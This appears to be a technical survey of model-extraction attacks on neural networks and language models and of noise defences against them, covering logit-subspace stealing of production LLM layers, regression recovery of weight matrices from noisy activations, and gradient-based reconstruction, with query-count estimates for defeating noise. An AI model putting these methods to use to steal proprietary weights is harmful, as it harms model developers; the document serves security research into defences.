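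The paper's main finding is that independent noise is a weak defence. When a thief fits a polynomial to the answers, it gives a privacy level of roughly U/n, so after ten thousand queries the copy has about a ten-thousandth of the error that honest users face. Adding the same constant to every answer gives a higher privacy level, about U, because the thief learns the constant along with the model.

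*Order Disguise* goes further by exploiting how the thief chooses a polynomial. Suppose the true model is a cubic in one variable. The thief doesn't know this, so they fit polynomials of many orders and pick one by a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity. The developer adds errors that follow a polynomial of much higher order, computed from the thief's queries. This criterion then leads the thief to choose the high order and fit the added errors along with the model. If the queries follow a normal distribution, the misleading order can be 4 ln n for n queries, or about 37 for 10,000. The ratio of the copy's error to the utility loss grows at least as fast as (ln n)².

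The extra error comes from rare inputs. A high power of x can be modest at every point the thief has queried and enormous just beyond them. For a standard normal variable, the expected value of x²⁰ is about 655 million, but 1,000 random draws will typically average only tens of millions, because the expectation depends on rare extreme values. On the queries the thief sent, the copy's average squared error is just U, so the extra error matters little to a thief who uses the copy only on ordinary inputs. The method also requires the developer to know how the thief will fit the data. A thief who guessed that the model was a cubic, and fitted only cubics, would avoid much of the extra error.

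Wang and colleagues recommend noise that is correlated over long stretches of queries when the developer doesn't know the attack. If the correlation between the noise in two answers k queries apart falls as k^(−0.25), averaging 10,000 answers reduces the noise variance to roughly a tenth of its original value. With independent noise, it would fall to a ten-thousandth. The correlation would hinder researchers who average answers just as much as it hinders attackers.

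### The weights as a database

A theorem that Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003, before differential privacy existed, limits every defence of this kind. It concerns a database of n secret bits and queries that count the ones in a chosen subset. If someone answers the query for every subset with an error of at most E, an attacker can search for a string of bits consistent with all the answers. Any such string differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

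The proof starts with the subset of places where the attacker's string has a one and the true string has a zero. The true count there is 0, so the published answer is at most E. The attacker's string is consistent with that answer to within E, so it has at most 2E ones there. The same argument covers the places where the strings differ in the other direction, so they differ in at most 4E places. With a million bits and errors of up to 1,000, the attacker gets at least 99.6% of the bits right.

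There are far too many subsets to query them all, so *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) regards this version as having little practical relevance. The famous version needs far fewer queries. According to *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), about n log n random queries are enough to break privacy in a reasonable computing time if the noise on each answer is much smaller than √n. In simulations with normally distributed noise, *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) recovered more than 95% of a 100-bit database from 1,150 queries and more than 99% from 2,050. Making some answers arbitrarily wrong adds little protection, since *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes attacks that still work when 23.9% of the answers are wrong in this way.

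The theorem fits the last layer of a language model best. Each logit is the dot product of h with one row of W, so it is a linear query on that row, much like a subset count. An attacker can't choose h freely, but can vary it by sending many different prompts. If every weight were 0 or 1 and the attacker knew h, the theorem would apply almost directly.

Model weights are real numbers rather than single bits, and an attacker learns their leading digits long before their last ones. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) notes that most of the privacy literature concerns discrete databases, and that the best possible error for real-valued secrets appears to be unknown when the attacker must choose all the queries in advance. If the noise is normally distributed, the attacker can estimate the weights directly with ordinary regression. The theorem fits deeper layers less well because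 their outputs are not linear in all the weights at once.

Noise at the √n threshold does much more damage in a neural network than in a statistical database, because statisticians mostly want the total, while the useful information in a network is in the variation. Suppose a database has 4,096 bits, half of them ones. A random subset contains about 1,024 ones, give or take 23. Noise of size √n = 64 changes that count by only 6%, so the count is still useful. Now suppose that a row of W and the vector h each consist of 4,096 values of +1 or −1 in random order. Their dot product averages zero and is typically within about 64 of it, so noise of size 64 is as large as the signal.

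### If nobody can tell two models apart

If ε is small, the neighbouring relation can only include models that are about equally good at whatever users are allowed to ask. Making a strong model's answers indistinguishable from a weak model's would keep a thief from knowing which model they were copying, but customers wouldn't know which one they were paying for either. Any judgment a customer makes from the answers is post-processing, so the guarantee applies to it too. If 100 answers are enough to show that one model writes better code than another, then those answers distinguish the two, and no guarantee with a small ε can cover that pair.

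A developer can't hide a capability from the people who are meant to use it, but being able to use it doesn't necessarily let them copy it. A customer may learn from a few games that a model plays chess well and still be far from having a model that plays chess. Differential privacy over the weights is stricter than a developer needs, because it is meant to prevent people from recognizing a capability as well as stealing it. A limit on queries can let customers recognize a capability without being able to steal it, as long as thieves can't pool many accounts. However, training a second model on the answers may take fewer queries than recovering the weights.

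*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) compares the errors faced by honest users with those of attackers who copy the model. In its central case, a two-class model answers by tossing a fair coin in a region that contains 20% of the queries, so honest users receive wrong answers to 10% of their queries. The true model and a rival that gives the opposite label everywhere in the region fit these answers equally well. An attacker who chooses between them at random gets a copy that is wrong on either none or 20% of inputs, which averages 10%, the same error rate that honest users face.

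Xian and colleagues find the same tendency in the published results for the boundary layer. After 1,000 queries, about 90% of the answers honest users got were correct, and the thief's copy agreed with the original on about 62% of inputs. As queries increased to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80%.

Either honest users or the thief can end up with better results. In one of their examples with a simple linear classifier, the thief's queries fell mostly on one side of the boundary, and honest users got 98% while the thief got 90%. With more balanced queries and a different defence, the thief got 92% and honest users 86%. Flipping each label at random with the same probability is worse still for the developer. If that probability is below one half, the thief can recover the model exactly, given enough queries. A customer who asks one question has a 20% chance of a wrong answer if the flip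 probability is 20%, while the thief can average out the errors over many queries.

The objection does not apply to two sets of weights that compute the same function. Take a hidden unit that contributes a · max(0, w·x + b) to a network's output. Doubling w and b and halving a leaves every output the same. So does swapping two units together with their connections. Even without noise, no number of output queries can reveal which version the developer has. The developer's exact list of weights can therefore stay secret without any loss to honest users.

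That secret gives little protection, because any of the equivalent lists of weights gives a thief the same capabilities. Ambiguity protects databases better. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases can be compatible with the same published statistics, so an attacker may reconstruct the wrong one. A wrong database attributes illnesses to people who don't have them.

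## Recovering a linear layer from noisy outputs

An attacker who sees the activations on both sides of a weight matrix can recover the matrix by ordinary regression, even when the noise on the outputs is as strong as the outputs. This could happen in many places in a transformer. A layer as a whole isn't linear, but most of its weights belong to matrices that each apply a linear map. For example, one matrix turns the activations of the layer's neurons into an update to the residual stream. A researcher studying those neurons may well ask to see both the activations and the update.

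### Regression through the noise

Take one row a of the matrix, which holds the d weights behind a single output. For each token, the attacker sees an input vector x and the noisy output

y = a·x + e

where e is random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. After n tokens, the attacker stacks the inputs into a matrix X with n rows and the outputs into a vector y. Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

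â = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Since y = Xa + e, this estimate misses the true weights by

â − a = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe

Suppose the coordinates of x vary independently around zero with standard deviation s. Each diagonal entry of XᵀX adds up n squares and comes to about ns², while the terms in the other entries mostly cancel out. Each entry of Xᵀe adds up n products of random sign, so its typical size is only sσ√n. Dividing the second by the first gives

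error per weight ≈ σ/(s√n)

Suppose a row a of the weight matrix has 4,096 weights of typical size w, and the entries of the input x have typical size s. The exact output a·x is a sum of 4,096 terms of random sign, so its typical size is about √4,096 · ws = 64ws. If the noise is equally large (σ = 64ws), the error per weight after a million input-output pairs is 64ws/(1,000s) = 0.064w, or about 6% of a typical weight. The same pairs work for every row, so the attacker recovers all 16.8 million weights of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from them. A thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each supply the million pairs, because the model computes an activation for every token.

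An error of 6% is smaller than the error from storing the weights in 4 bits. If the weights follow a normal distribution, rounding them to 16 evenly spaced levels changes them by more than 10% of their typical size, even with the best spacing. The stolen matrix also computes outputs about 16 times more accurately than the interface reports them. If the noise were ten times stronger, the attacker would need a hundred times as many pairs for the same accuracy.

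In real activations, the coordinates are correlated and some combinations of them hardly vary. Chen and Caramanis (2012), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Noisy and Missing Data*, quote a standard bound on the error of least squares that still falls as 1/√n, but grows as the variance of the inputs in their least variable direction shrinks. An attacker may therefore learn very little about some combinations of weights, but these are the ones that matter least on ordinary text. If new inputs resemble the old ones, the typical error in the copy's outputs is σ√(d/n), again 6% of the signal in the example, whether or not the coordinates are correlated.

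### Noise on the inputs

So far the attacker has seen exact inputs. If the developer also adds noise with standard deviation τ to every input coordinate, the attacker sees z = x + u instead of x. Let Z be the matrix of these noisy inputs. The diagonal entries of ZᵀZ are now about n(s² + τ²), because the noise adds its own variance, but Zᵀy is still about ns²a, because the input noise has nothing to do with the outputs. The regression therefore gives

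â ≈ a · s²/(s² + τ²)

When the noise is as strong as the inputs, every estimated weight is half its true size. More data won't fix this, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. With correlated inputs, the weights also shrink unevenly, losing a larger share along directions in which the inputs vary less.

An attacker who knows τ can subtract the extra variance before solving:

â = (ZᵀZ − nτ²I)⁻¹Zᵀy

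Here I is the identity matrix. Chen and Caramanis give finite-sample error bounds for this estimator. In the example above, with noise as strong as the signal on both sides of the matrix, the corrected estimate has an error of about 13% per weight instead of 6%. Collecting four times as many pairs brings the error back to 6%.

Developers who rely on differential privacy usually publish the noise level, since the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping it secret. Hiding it would hinder an attacker somewhat. Chen and Caramanis found in simulations that related methods do considerably worse when given the wrong noise variance. But if the noise is drawn anew for each query, an attacker can measure its level by repeating a query and seeing how much the answers differ.

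The attacker can also avoid needing the noise level by using an instrumental variable, a measurement that is correlated with the true input but not with the noise. If the noise is drawn fresh for each query, a second answer to the same query works. If Z₂ holds the second set of noisy inputs, then Z₂ᵀZ is about ns²I, with no noise term to subtract. If the noise depends only on the prompt, repeating the query gives an identical answer, but a slightly reworded prompt should give a similar activation with different noise, which is enough for this method.

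All this assumes that the developer adds noise to a copy of the activation. If the developer adds it during the forward pass instead, the next matrix multiplies the noisy vector. An attacker who sees that vector and the matrix's exact output can write an exact linear equation for the weights, and 4,096 independent pairs are enough to solve for all of them.

### Why a hard problem in cryptography gives no protection

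Recovering a secret vector from noisy dot products resembles *learning with errors*, a problem cryptographers believe is hard enough to build encryption on. In learning with errors, the attacker sees random vectors and their dot products with the secret, each with a small error. The important difference is that the attacker in that problem sees only the remainder after dividing each noisy dot product by some number q.

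If q is 100, the values 1,003 and 1,103 both become 3, while 1,097 becomes 97. Regression works because outputs tend to rise or fall with each input in proportion to its weight. When the dot products wrap around many times, that relationship disappears, and averaging more samples doesn't restore it. Without errors, the attacker could still solve the equations by elimination, which also works on remainders. But elimination repeatedly adds multiples of the equations together, which makes the small errors grow until they cover the whole range from 0 to q.

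Activations don't wrap around as numbers do in modular arithmetic. Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues (2018), in *LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS*, studied the learning with errors (LWE) problem without that wrapping and with a secret made of whole numbers. Under mild conditions, they could solve it efficiently unless the variance of the errors was larger than that of the inputs by more than any polynomial factor. Whole numbers make the attacker's job easier, because an estimate within one half of the true value can be rounded to it. With 4,096 secret numbers and errors 100 times as large as a typical input coordinate, the formula for the error per weight suggests that roughly 700,000 samples would be enough to recover every secret number.

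Experts have confused the two problems before. Some implementations of BLISS, a digital signature scheme, leaked a noisy linear function of the secret key. Earlier researchers thought this leak was useless to an attacker because it looked like learning with errors. Bootle and colleagues noticed that, unlike learning with errors, it involved no remainders, and they used it to build an attack that works on every key. An earlier attack, which used a different leak, worked on about 7% of keys.

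A developer could release only the remainders of activations, but these would be useless for most research because a linear probe depends on the same correlations as the attacker's regression.

### What the logits reveal on their own

An attacker can learn a good deal about a language model's last matrix, W, without seeing the matrix's inputs. The logits are Wh, where h is the input vector with d entries and W has one row for each of the T tokens in the vocabulary, so every logit vector is a combination of the d columns of W. If d were 2 and T were 3, the logit vectors would be points in three-dimensional space that all lie on one plane. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, the logit vectors have 32,000 entries but lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace.

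Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack. They send many random prompts, stack the logit vectors into a matrix Q, and compute its singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the model has width d, the first d singular values are substantial and the rest are almost zero, so the position of the drop reveals the width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048. The attack's estimate was within 1 of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but makes noticeable use of only 757 directions.

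The same computation gives most of the matrix W. Singular value decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, and Carlini and colleagues prove that UΣ = W G for some unknown d by d matrix G. Part of the ambiguity from G is unavoidable, because a model with a rotated W and correspondingly rotated earlier layers would give the same logits. For Llama 2 7B, G has 16.8 million entries, compared with 131 million in W. Carlini and colleagues also describe a way to reduce the ambiguity to a rotation, which halves the number of unknowns, but they demonstrated it only on a tiny 14-million-parameter model because the computation required rises so steeply with width.

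If a research interface shows h as well as the logits, the attacker can regress the logits on h and recover W itself, without ambiguity.

Commercial services didn't return whole logit vectors, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. They added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which put all four in the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. The differences between the five log-probabilities then gave the four logits relative to that token. For a vocabulary of 100,000, about 25,000 queries give one full vector.

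"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting, with OpenAI's permission, the whole output projection matrix of ada for about $4 and that of babbage for about $12, confirming widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked the researchers not to publish. The paper estimates that extracting the full matrices of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but the researchers didn't do so.

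*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but widths are usually powers of two, and a few hundred corrupted answers would explain the difference.

They also had to handle randomness, because OpenAI's service chose among several slightly different outputs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. In every query, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The difference between those two log-probabilities identified which version had answered, so they could combine only answers from the same version. With four versions, the number of queries needed for a vector rises from about 25,000 to 133,000.

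It is less clear what a thief gains from one layer. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, because the computation between layers isn't linear. Finlayson and colleagues think providers should consider leaving the layer recoverable, because its subspace works as a signature of the model. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, a customer can infer that the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

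### Rounded weights, noisy logits and the providers' response

Rounding the model's weights doesn't prevent the attack. Carlini and colleagues ran it on Llama 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same width from the same number of queries each time. A rounded W still has d columns, so its logits still lie in a d-dimensional subspace.

Rounding the weights could even help the thief. Infinitely many matrices W G are consistent with the logits, but if the developer stores W in 4 or 8 bits, only the right G should put every entry on one of the allowed values. Finding that G would give a nearly exact copy of the stored matrix. Carlini and colleagues warn that such problems are very hard in general, though particular cases may be easier. The comparison with lattice cryptography does apply here.

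They also added normally distributed noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage, keeping it the same whenever a prompt was repeated, and measured the error in the extracted matrix at different noise levels. More noise made extraction less accurate, but they call the experiment preliminary, and they didn't measure how much the noise would make the outputs less useful to users.

A more unusual defence uses noise to disguise the model's width. The developer adds extra columns to W, perpendicular to the existing ones, and extends h with random numbers that multiply them. If the new columns are small enough, the predictions hardly change. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 this way. The defence hides the weights less well than the width, because the columns of the real W are still in the subspace that the attacker finds.

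After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major models no longer allow the queries the original attack needed. Slower attacks are still possible. If an interface still accepts a bias, an attacker can find each logit without any log-probabilities by adjusting the bias until the chosen token changes. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the original. Withdrawing logits is also not a solution for a laboratory that wants to give them to researchers.

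### Noise that depends on the prompt

Boyle and colleagues tried to hide a model's width by adding noise to its logits while keeping the logits available. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, and attacked it with 10,000 prompts made of random pairs of tokens. They tested normally distributed noise and noise that added a fixed amount to a random share of the logits. When they added 0.1 to half of the logits, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. Adding 0.5 left a visible bend in the same place, and with 1 or 2 the attack no longer revealed the width.

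Averaging easily defeated noise drawn anew for each query. When the noise added 2 to half of the logits, about 40 repeats of each prompt were enough to recover the width. Using the same noise for every prompt is no better, since it shifts all the logit vectors by the same amount and adds at most one dimension to the subspace they span.

Two more elaborate kinds of noise also failed:

- *Sorted noise* is meant to preserve the model's ranking of tokens. For each prompt, the developer draws 32,000 random numbers and gives the largest to the token with the highest logit, the second largest to the next, and so on. When Boyle and colleagues analysed this noise alone, without the logits, its singular values still revealed the width. With so many draws, the sorted numbers are nearly the same every time, so the noise is almost a fixed function of the logits and carries much of the same information.
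- *Multiplicative noise* scales each logit vector by a random factor between 1 and 11. This damaged the model's output without hindering the attack. Multiplying a vector by a number changes its length but leaves it in the same subspace.

Boyle and colleagues settled on prompt-dependent noise, which stays the same when an attacker repeats a prompt. They generate it from the output of a pseudorandom function that takes the model's last hidden state and a secret key. This output looks random to anyone without the key. The idea comes from text watermarking, where the last few tokens determine the noise. Relying on only those tokens would be unsafe here, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same few tokens and get the same noise each time.

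If the noise is computed from the hidden state, an attacker may still be able to reduce it by averaging. This would work if the same prompt gives slightly different hidden states on different machines, because the function returns completely different noise for each version. The varying outputs that Finlayson and colleagues observed suggest that hidden states do differ in this way. Boyle and colleagues mention computing the noise from the full text of the prompt instead, which would avoid this problem.

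Their last variant multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, applies the function softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), and then adds noise. The multiplication moves the logits of the most likely tokens further apart, so the noise is less likely to change their order. Softplus leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. Softplus alone doesn't work, because an attacker can invert it. Boyle and colleagues also found ways around softplus with fixed-size noise, one of which gave a width of about 3,600. None of the attacks they tried worked against softplus with normally distributed noise.

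They measured the loss in model quality by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and by how many of the 50 most likely tokens stayed in the top 50.

| Change to Mistral-7B's logits | MMLU score | Top-50 overlap | Did an attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 added to a quarter of tokens | 54.6% | 81% | No |
| 2 added to half of tokens | 49.3% | 66% | No |
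| Normal noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 85% | No |
| Normal noise on half of tokens | 53.7% | 76% | No |
| Softplus only | 57.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Softplus, normal noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.6% | 94% | No |

The normal noise has a standard deviation of 1. The MMLU scores fall because Boyle and colleagues use the noisy logits to choose the model's next token. A research interface could add noise only to a released copy of the logits, so its users would care more about how much the copy differs from the original. Softplus is the worst of these methods by that standard, because on average it moves about half of the probability to different tokens, compared with 14% for normal noise on a quarter of tokens. A researcher who only wants to know which tokens the model prefers might accept this, but one studying its confidence could not.

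### How many prompts would defeat prompt-dependent noise?

Boyle and colleagues tried to average out their own noise using up to 50 sets of 10,000 prompts, and the width stayed hidden. But each set contained different prompts, so the logits were averaged together along with the noise, which they suspect is why the attack failed. An attacker could instead stack all 500,000 logit vectors into one tall matrix without averaging them.

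The following calculation estimates how well that would work against plain additive noise. Nobody has reported carrying out this attack.

Suppose the noise on every logit is independent with variance σ², and let λ be the variance of the true logits along one direction of the subspace. Boyle and colleagues use Weyl's inequality, by which noise can't move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the noise. For N prompts and T tokens, that limit is about σ(√N + √T), while the signal's singular value along that direction is about √(Nλ). By this argument, no number of prompts would guarantee that the attacker can detect a direction with λ below σ².

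Weyl's inequality allows for the worst possible noise, though, and random noise is much more predictable. As the number of prompts grows, it spreads almost evenly over all directions, so even a small excess in one of them stands out. A standard result on spiked covariance matrices, which describe data with a few strong directions in uniform noise, puts the threshold at

λ/σ² > √(T/N)

With N = 10,000 and T = 32,000, as in the experiments on Mistral-7B, the right-hand side is 1.79, so any direction in which the variance of the signal is less than 1.79 times that of the noise stays hidden. The threshold falls to 0.18 with a million prompts and 0.018 with 100 million, so noise of a fixed size can't hide a direction from someone who sends enough prompts.

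To find the exact width, the attacker has to detect even the weakest directions. In one experiment, adding 0.5 to half of the logits produced noise with a variance of 0.0625 and left a bend at 4,096, so by the formula the weakest directions have a λ of roughly 0.11. In another, adding 2 to half of the logits gave a variance of 1, and detecting those directions would then take 32,000/0.11², or about 2.6 million prompts.

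The averaging experiment gives a higher figure. Against fresh noise, the attack repeated each of 10,000 prompts 40 times, for 400,000 queries in total. The repetition divides the variance of the noise by 40, which lowers the threshold for λ by the same factor. To lower it that far with new prompts instead of repeats, an attacker needs 40² = 1,600 times as many prompts, or 16 million. By this estimate, prompt-dependent noise doesn't stop the attack but makes it take 40 times as many queries.

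Recovering the layer takes far fewer prompts when the noise is weaker, because the number of prompts grows with the square of the noise variance. Normal noise on a quarter of the tokens, which was the least damaging additive noise in the table, has an average variance of 0.25. At that variance, the same two estimates become 160,000 and 1 million prompts.

These figures are only a guide. The formula assumes a small number of strong directions, but here 4,096 out of 32,000 contain signal. Just above the threshold, the attacker learns only roughly where a direction points, so recovering the matrix accurately would take more data than counting its columns. But the attacker might need fewer queries if they make tiny changes to each prompt, which would give nearly the same logits with new noise and make averaging worthwhile again.

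If the interface returns logits at every position in a prompt, 16,000 prompts of a thousand tokens would supply about 16 million vectors, or about a terabyte at two bytes per number. A developer could easily notice or forbid a download of that size, so a cap on the total amount released may protect the matrix better than the noise does.

The calculation doesn't cover the softplus variant, because softplus curves the subspace and the random factors change its shape from prompt to prompt. But each released value still tends to rise with the true logit, so an attacker who also sees h may be able to fit the rows of W with an adjusted regression.

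If the noise is simply added to the logits, an attacker who sees h can estimate W without using the singular values. When the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of 1, regressing the logits on the exact h for a million tokens gives a copy of W that typically predicts each noise-free logit to within about 0.06. Making the noise depend on the prompt does nothing to prevent this.

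## What gradients reveal and what noise on them hides

An attacker who can query input gradients can read off the weights of a linear layer without regression. If a model computes f(x) = w·x, changing one coordinate of x changes the output by that amount times the matching weight, so the gradient of f is w at every input. One gradient query therefore returns all d weights, while recovering them from exact outputs would take d queries.

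The last matrix of a language model, W, is a linear layer, so the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the layer's input, h, is that token's row of W. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, a researcher who requests this gradient for every token in the vocabulary gets all 131 million weights of W exactly. Earlier layers are harder to recover because the network as a whole isn't linear, though many networks are piecewise linear.

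### Cells and jumps

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

The sum runs over h hidden units (h is a number here, not the final vector). Aᵢ is the row of weights that feeds unit i, and wᵢ is the weight on that unit's output. Unit i is on when Aᵢ·x is positive, so the points where Aᵢ·x = 0 form a flat boundary. These boundaries divide the input space into cells. Within a cell the same units stay on, f is linear, and its gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over those units. When x crosses one boundary, that unit switches on or off and the gradient changes by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. An attacker who subtracts the gradients on either side gets the unit's row, scaled by its output weight.

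Take a network with two inputs and two units. The first has w₁ = 5 and A₁ = (0.6, 0.8), so its scaled row is (3, 4). The second has w₂ = −2 and A₂ = (1, 0), which gives (−2, 0). Along the line x = (t, 2.4) the gradient takes three values:

| Position on the line | Units on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t below −3.2 | None | (0, 0) |
| t between −3.2 and 0 | First | (3, 4) |
| t above 0 | Both | (1, 4) |

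Milli and colleagues find the jumps by binary search:

1. The attacker picks a random line and asks for the gradients at two distant points on it and at the midpoint.
2. If the gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, the attacker keeps the left half. Otherwise, if the midpoint and the right end differ, the attacker keeps the right half.
3. The attacker repeats this until the interval is very short, then subtracts the gradients at its two ends to get one scaled row.
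4. The next search starts just to the right of that jump, and the attacker continues until all h rows are found.

In the example, a search from −10 to 6 starts at the midpoint, −2. The gradient is (3, 4) there and (0, 0) at the left end, so the jump is in the left half. Midpoints at −6, −4 and −3 narrow the jump's location to between −4 and −3, and the attacker eventually obtains (3, 4). The second search gives (−2, 0).

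A jump does not reveal the sign of the unit's row. A jump of (3, 4) could come from a unit with the row (0.6, 0.8) switching on, or from one with the row (−0.6, −0.8) switching off. Milli and colleagues determine the signs with 2h output queries, at h points within one cell and at their mirror images. Solving the resulting 2h linear equations gives the correct sign for every unit. In the small example the attacker can skip this step, because a gradient of zero at the far left means both units are off there.

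The method needs on the order of h log h gradient queries. Each search takes roughly 5 log₂ h halvings, or about 50 for a network with 1,000 units, so the attacker needs around 50,000 gradients. No method could use many fewer, because the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient contains only d numbers. An attacker who sees only outputs can estimate each gradient by changing one coordinate at a time, which takes about d times as many queries, or some 200 million for a network with 4,096 inputs. Access to gradients reduces the number of queries but not the amount of data that leaves the server, since each gradient contains d numbers.

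The proof assumes that the network has no biases and that its rows are linearly independent, so there can't be more units than inputs. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives an example of what can go wrong without these assumptions. Three units can combine so that the slope goes from 0 to 1, then to −1, and back to 0 within a tiny distance. A search that compares the ends with the midpoint will usually miss this bump, and finding it takes a number of queries at least inversely proportional to its width. Milli and colleagues left open whether their result extends to deeper networks. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) later gave an algorithm that extracts networks with one more layer from outputs alone.

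Most recent language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and attention multiplies activations together, so the models' gradients change continuously rather than in jumps. An attacker would have to train a copy of the model instead.

### Training a copy to match the gradients

Milli and colleagues also tested that simpler approach by training a second network to match both the target's outputs and its gradients. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 output queries. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and nearly vanished when they used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

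Much of the advantage comes from how many numbers each query returns. Ten MNIST gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, compared with 10,000 in a thousand sets of ten class probabilities. But gradients also helped when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as input, the copy of the MNIST network reached 84% after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 output queries.

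*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker whose position is closer to that of a researcher with white-box access. The attacker holds the early layers of a network, sends activations to a server that holds the later ones, and gets back the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, but no predictions. Li and colleagues trained a substitute for the server's layers to match 100,000 gradients, using images from a related dataset. The target was a VGG-11 network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For comparison, a second attacker used 1,000 labelled images from the training set and no gradients.

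| Hidden layers | Copy's accuracy, from gradients | Copy's agreement with target, from gradients | Copy's accuracy, from 1,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.0% | 99.9% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 70.3% |

With eight hidden layers, matching gradients did little better than guessing. This is less reassuring for a research interface, because Li and colleagues' attacker saw gradients at only one layer. If the interface returns gradients at any layer a researcher names, an attacker could copy the last two layers, then the two before them, and so on, although errors would build up. The last column also suggests that good training data can help an attacker more than gradients do.

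### Extraction from explanations since 2018

Companies have a reason to release input gradients to ordinary customers, because the gradients show which parts of an input influenced a decision. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) shows how an attacker can use them to copy an image classifier without any real images. The attacker trains a generator to invent inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. Improving the generator requires knowing how the disagreement changes with each pixel. Earlier attackers estimated this from extra queries, but with the released gradient the attacker can calculate it exactly. After 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the method without gradients.

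Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 13 studies of extraction from explanations and concluded that the risk depends on how much of the raw gradient remains in what the service releases. Smoothed gradients, for instance, helped the MEGEX attack on some datasets but much less on CIFAR-10. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) also demonstrated an attack on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules. Oksuz and colleagues found little work on text or language models, so most of the evidence comes from images and tables.

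Explanations that only rank the inputs are much less useful than gradients for copying a model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) analyzed an attack that used LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for scoring how much each feature mattered, to decide which feature to change in the next query. Across six datasets and five families of model, choosing features at random worked about as well. LIME also returns the edges of the range that a feature falls in, and using them raised the copy's agreement with the target by up to 41 percentage points. But those edges are quartiles of background data, so an attacker with similar data can compute them without the service. By contrast, a gradient gives a direction computed from the model's own weights.

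### How many repeats does noise cost the attacker?

Suppose the developer of the two-unit network adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the gradient. The binary search then fails, even at σ = 0.001, because it treats two gradients as different unless they are exactly equal, and two noisy gradients never are. The attacker keeps the left half every time and ends up next to t = −10, where the true gradients are zero and subtracting one noisy gradient from another gives only noise.

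If the noise is weak, a threshold makes the search work again. The two jumps have lengths 5 and 2, so at σ = 0.1 the attacker can ignore any difference shorter than 1 and search as before.

If the noise is stronger, the attacker can average k answers at each point. The noise in each coordinate of the difference then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/k). Let J be the length of the smallest jump, and suppose the attacker counts any difference longer than J/2 as a jump. With two inputs, the chance of a false alarm is e^(−kJ²/16σ²), which falls to 1% when

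k ≈ 74 σ²/J²

At σ = 5 and J = 2, the attacker needs about 460 answers at each point. Doubling that number reduces false alarms to one in ten thousand.

With many inputs, the total length of the noise is a poor guide to how well it hides a jump. Random noise in d coordinates has a very predictable length, so an attacker who knows σ can subtract its expected contribution from the squared length of the difference. For large d, a jump stands out by about three standard deviations when

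k ≈ 8.5√d · σ²/J²

With 4,096 inputs, noise as long as the jump gives k ≈ 0.13, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat anything. To force 100 repeats, the developer would have to make the noise about 27 times as long as the jump.

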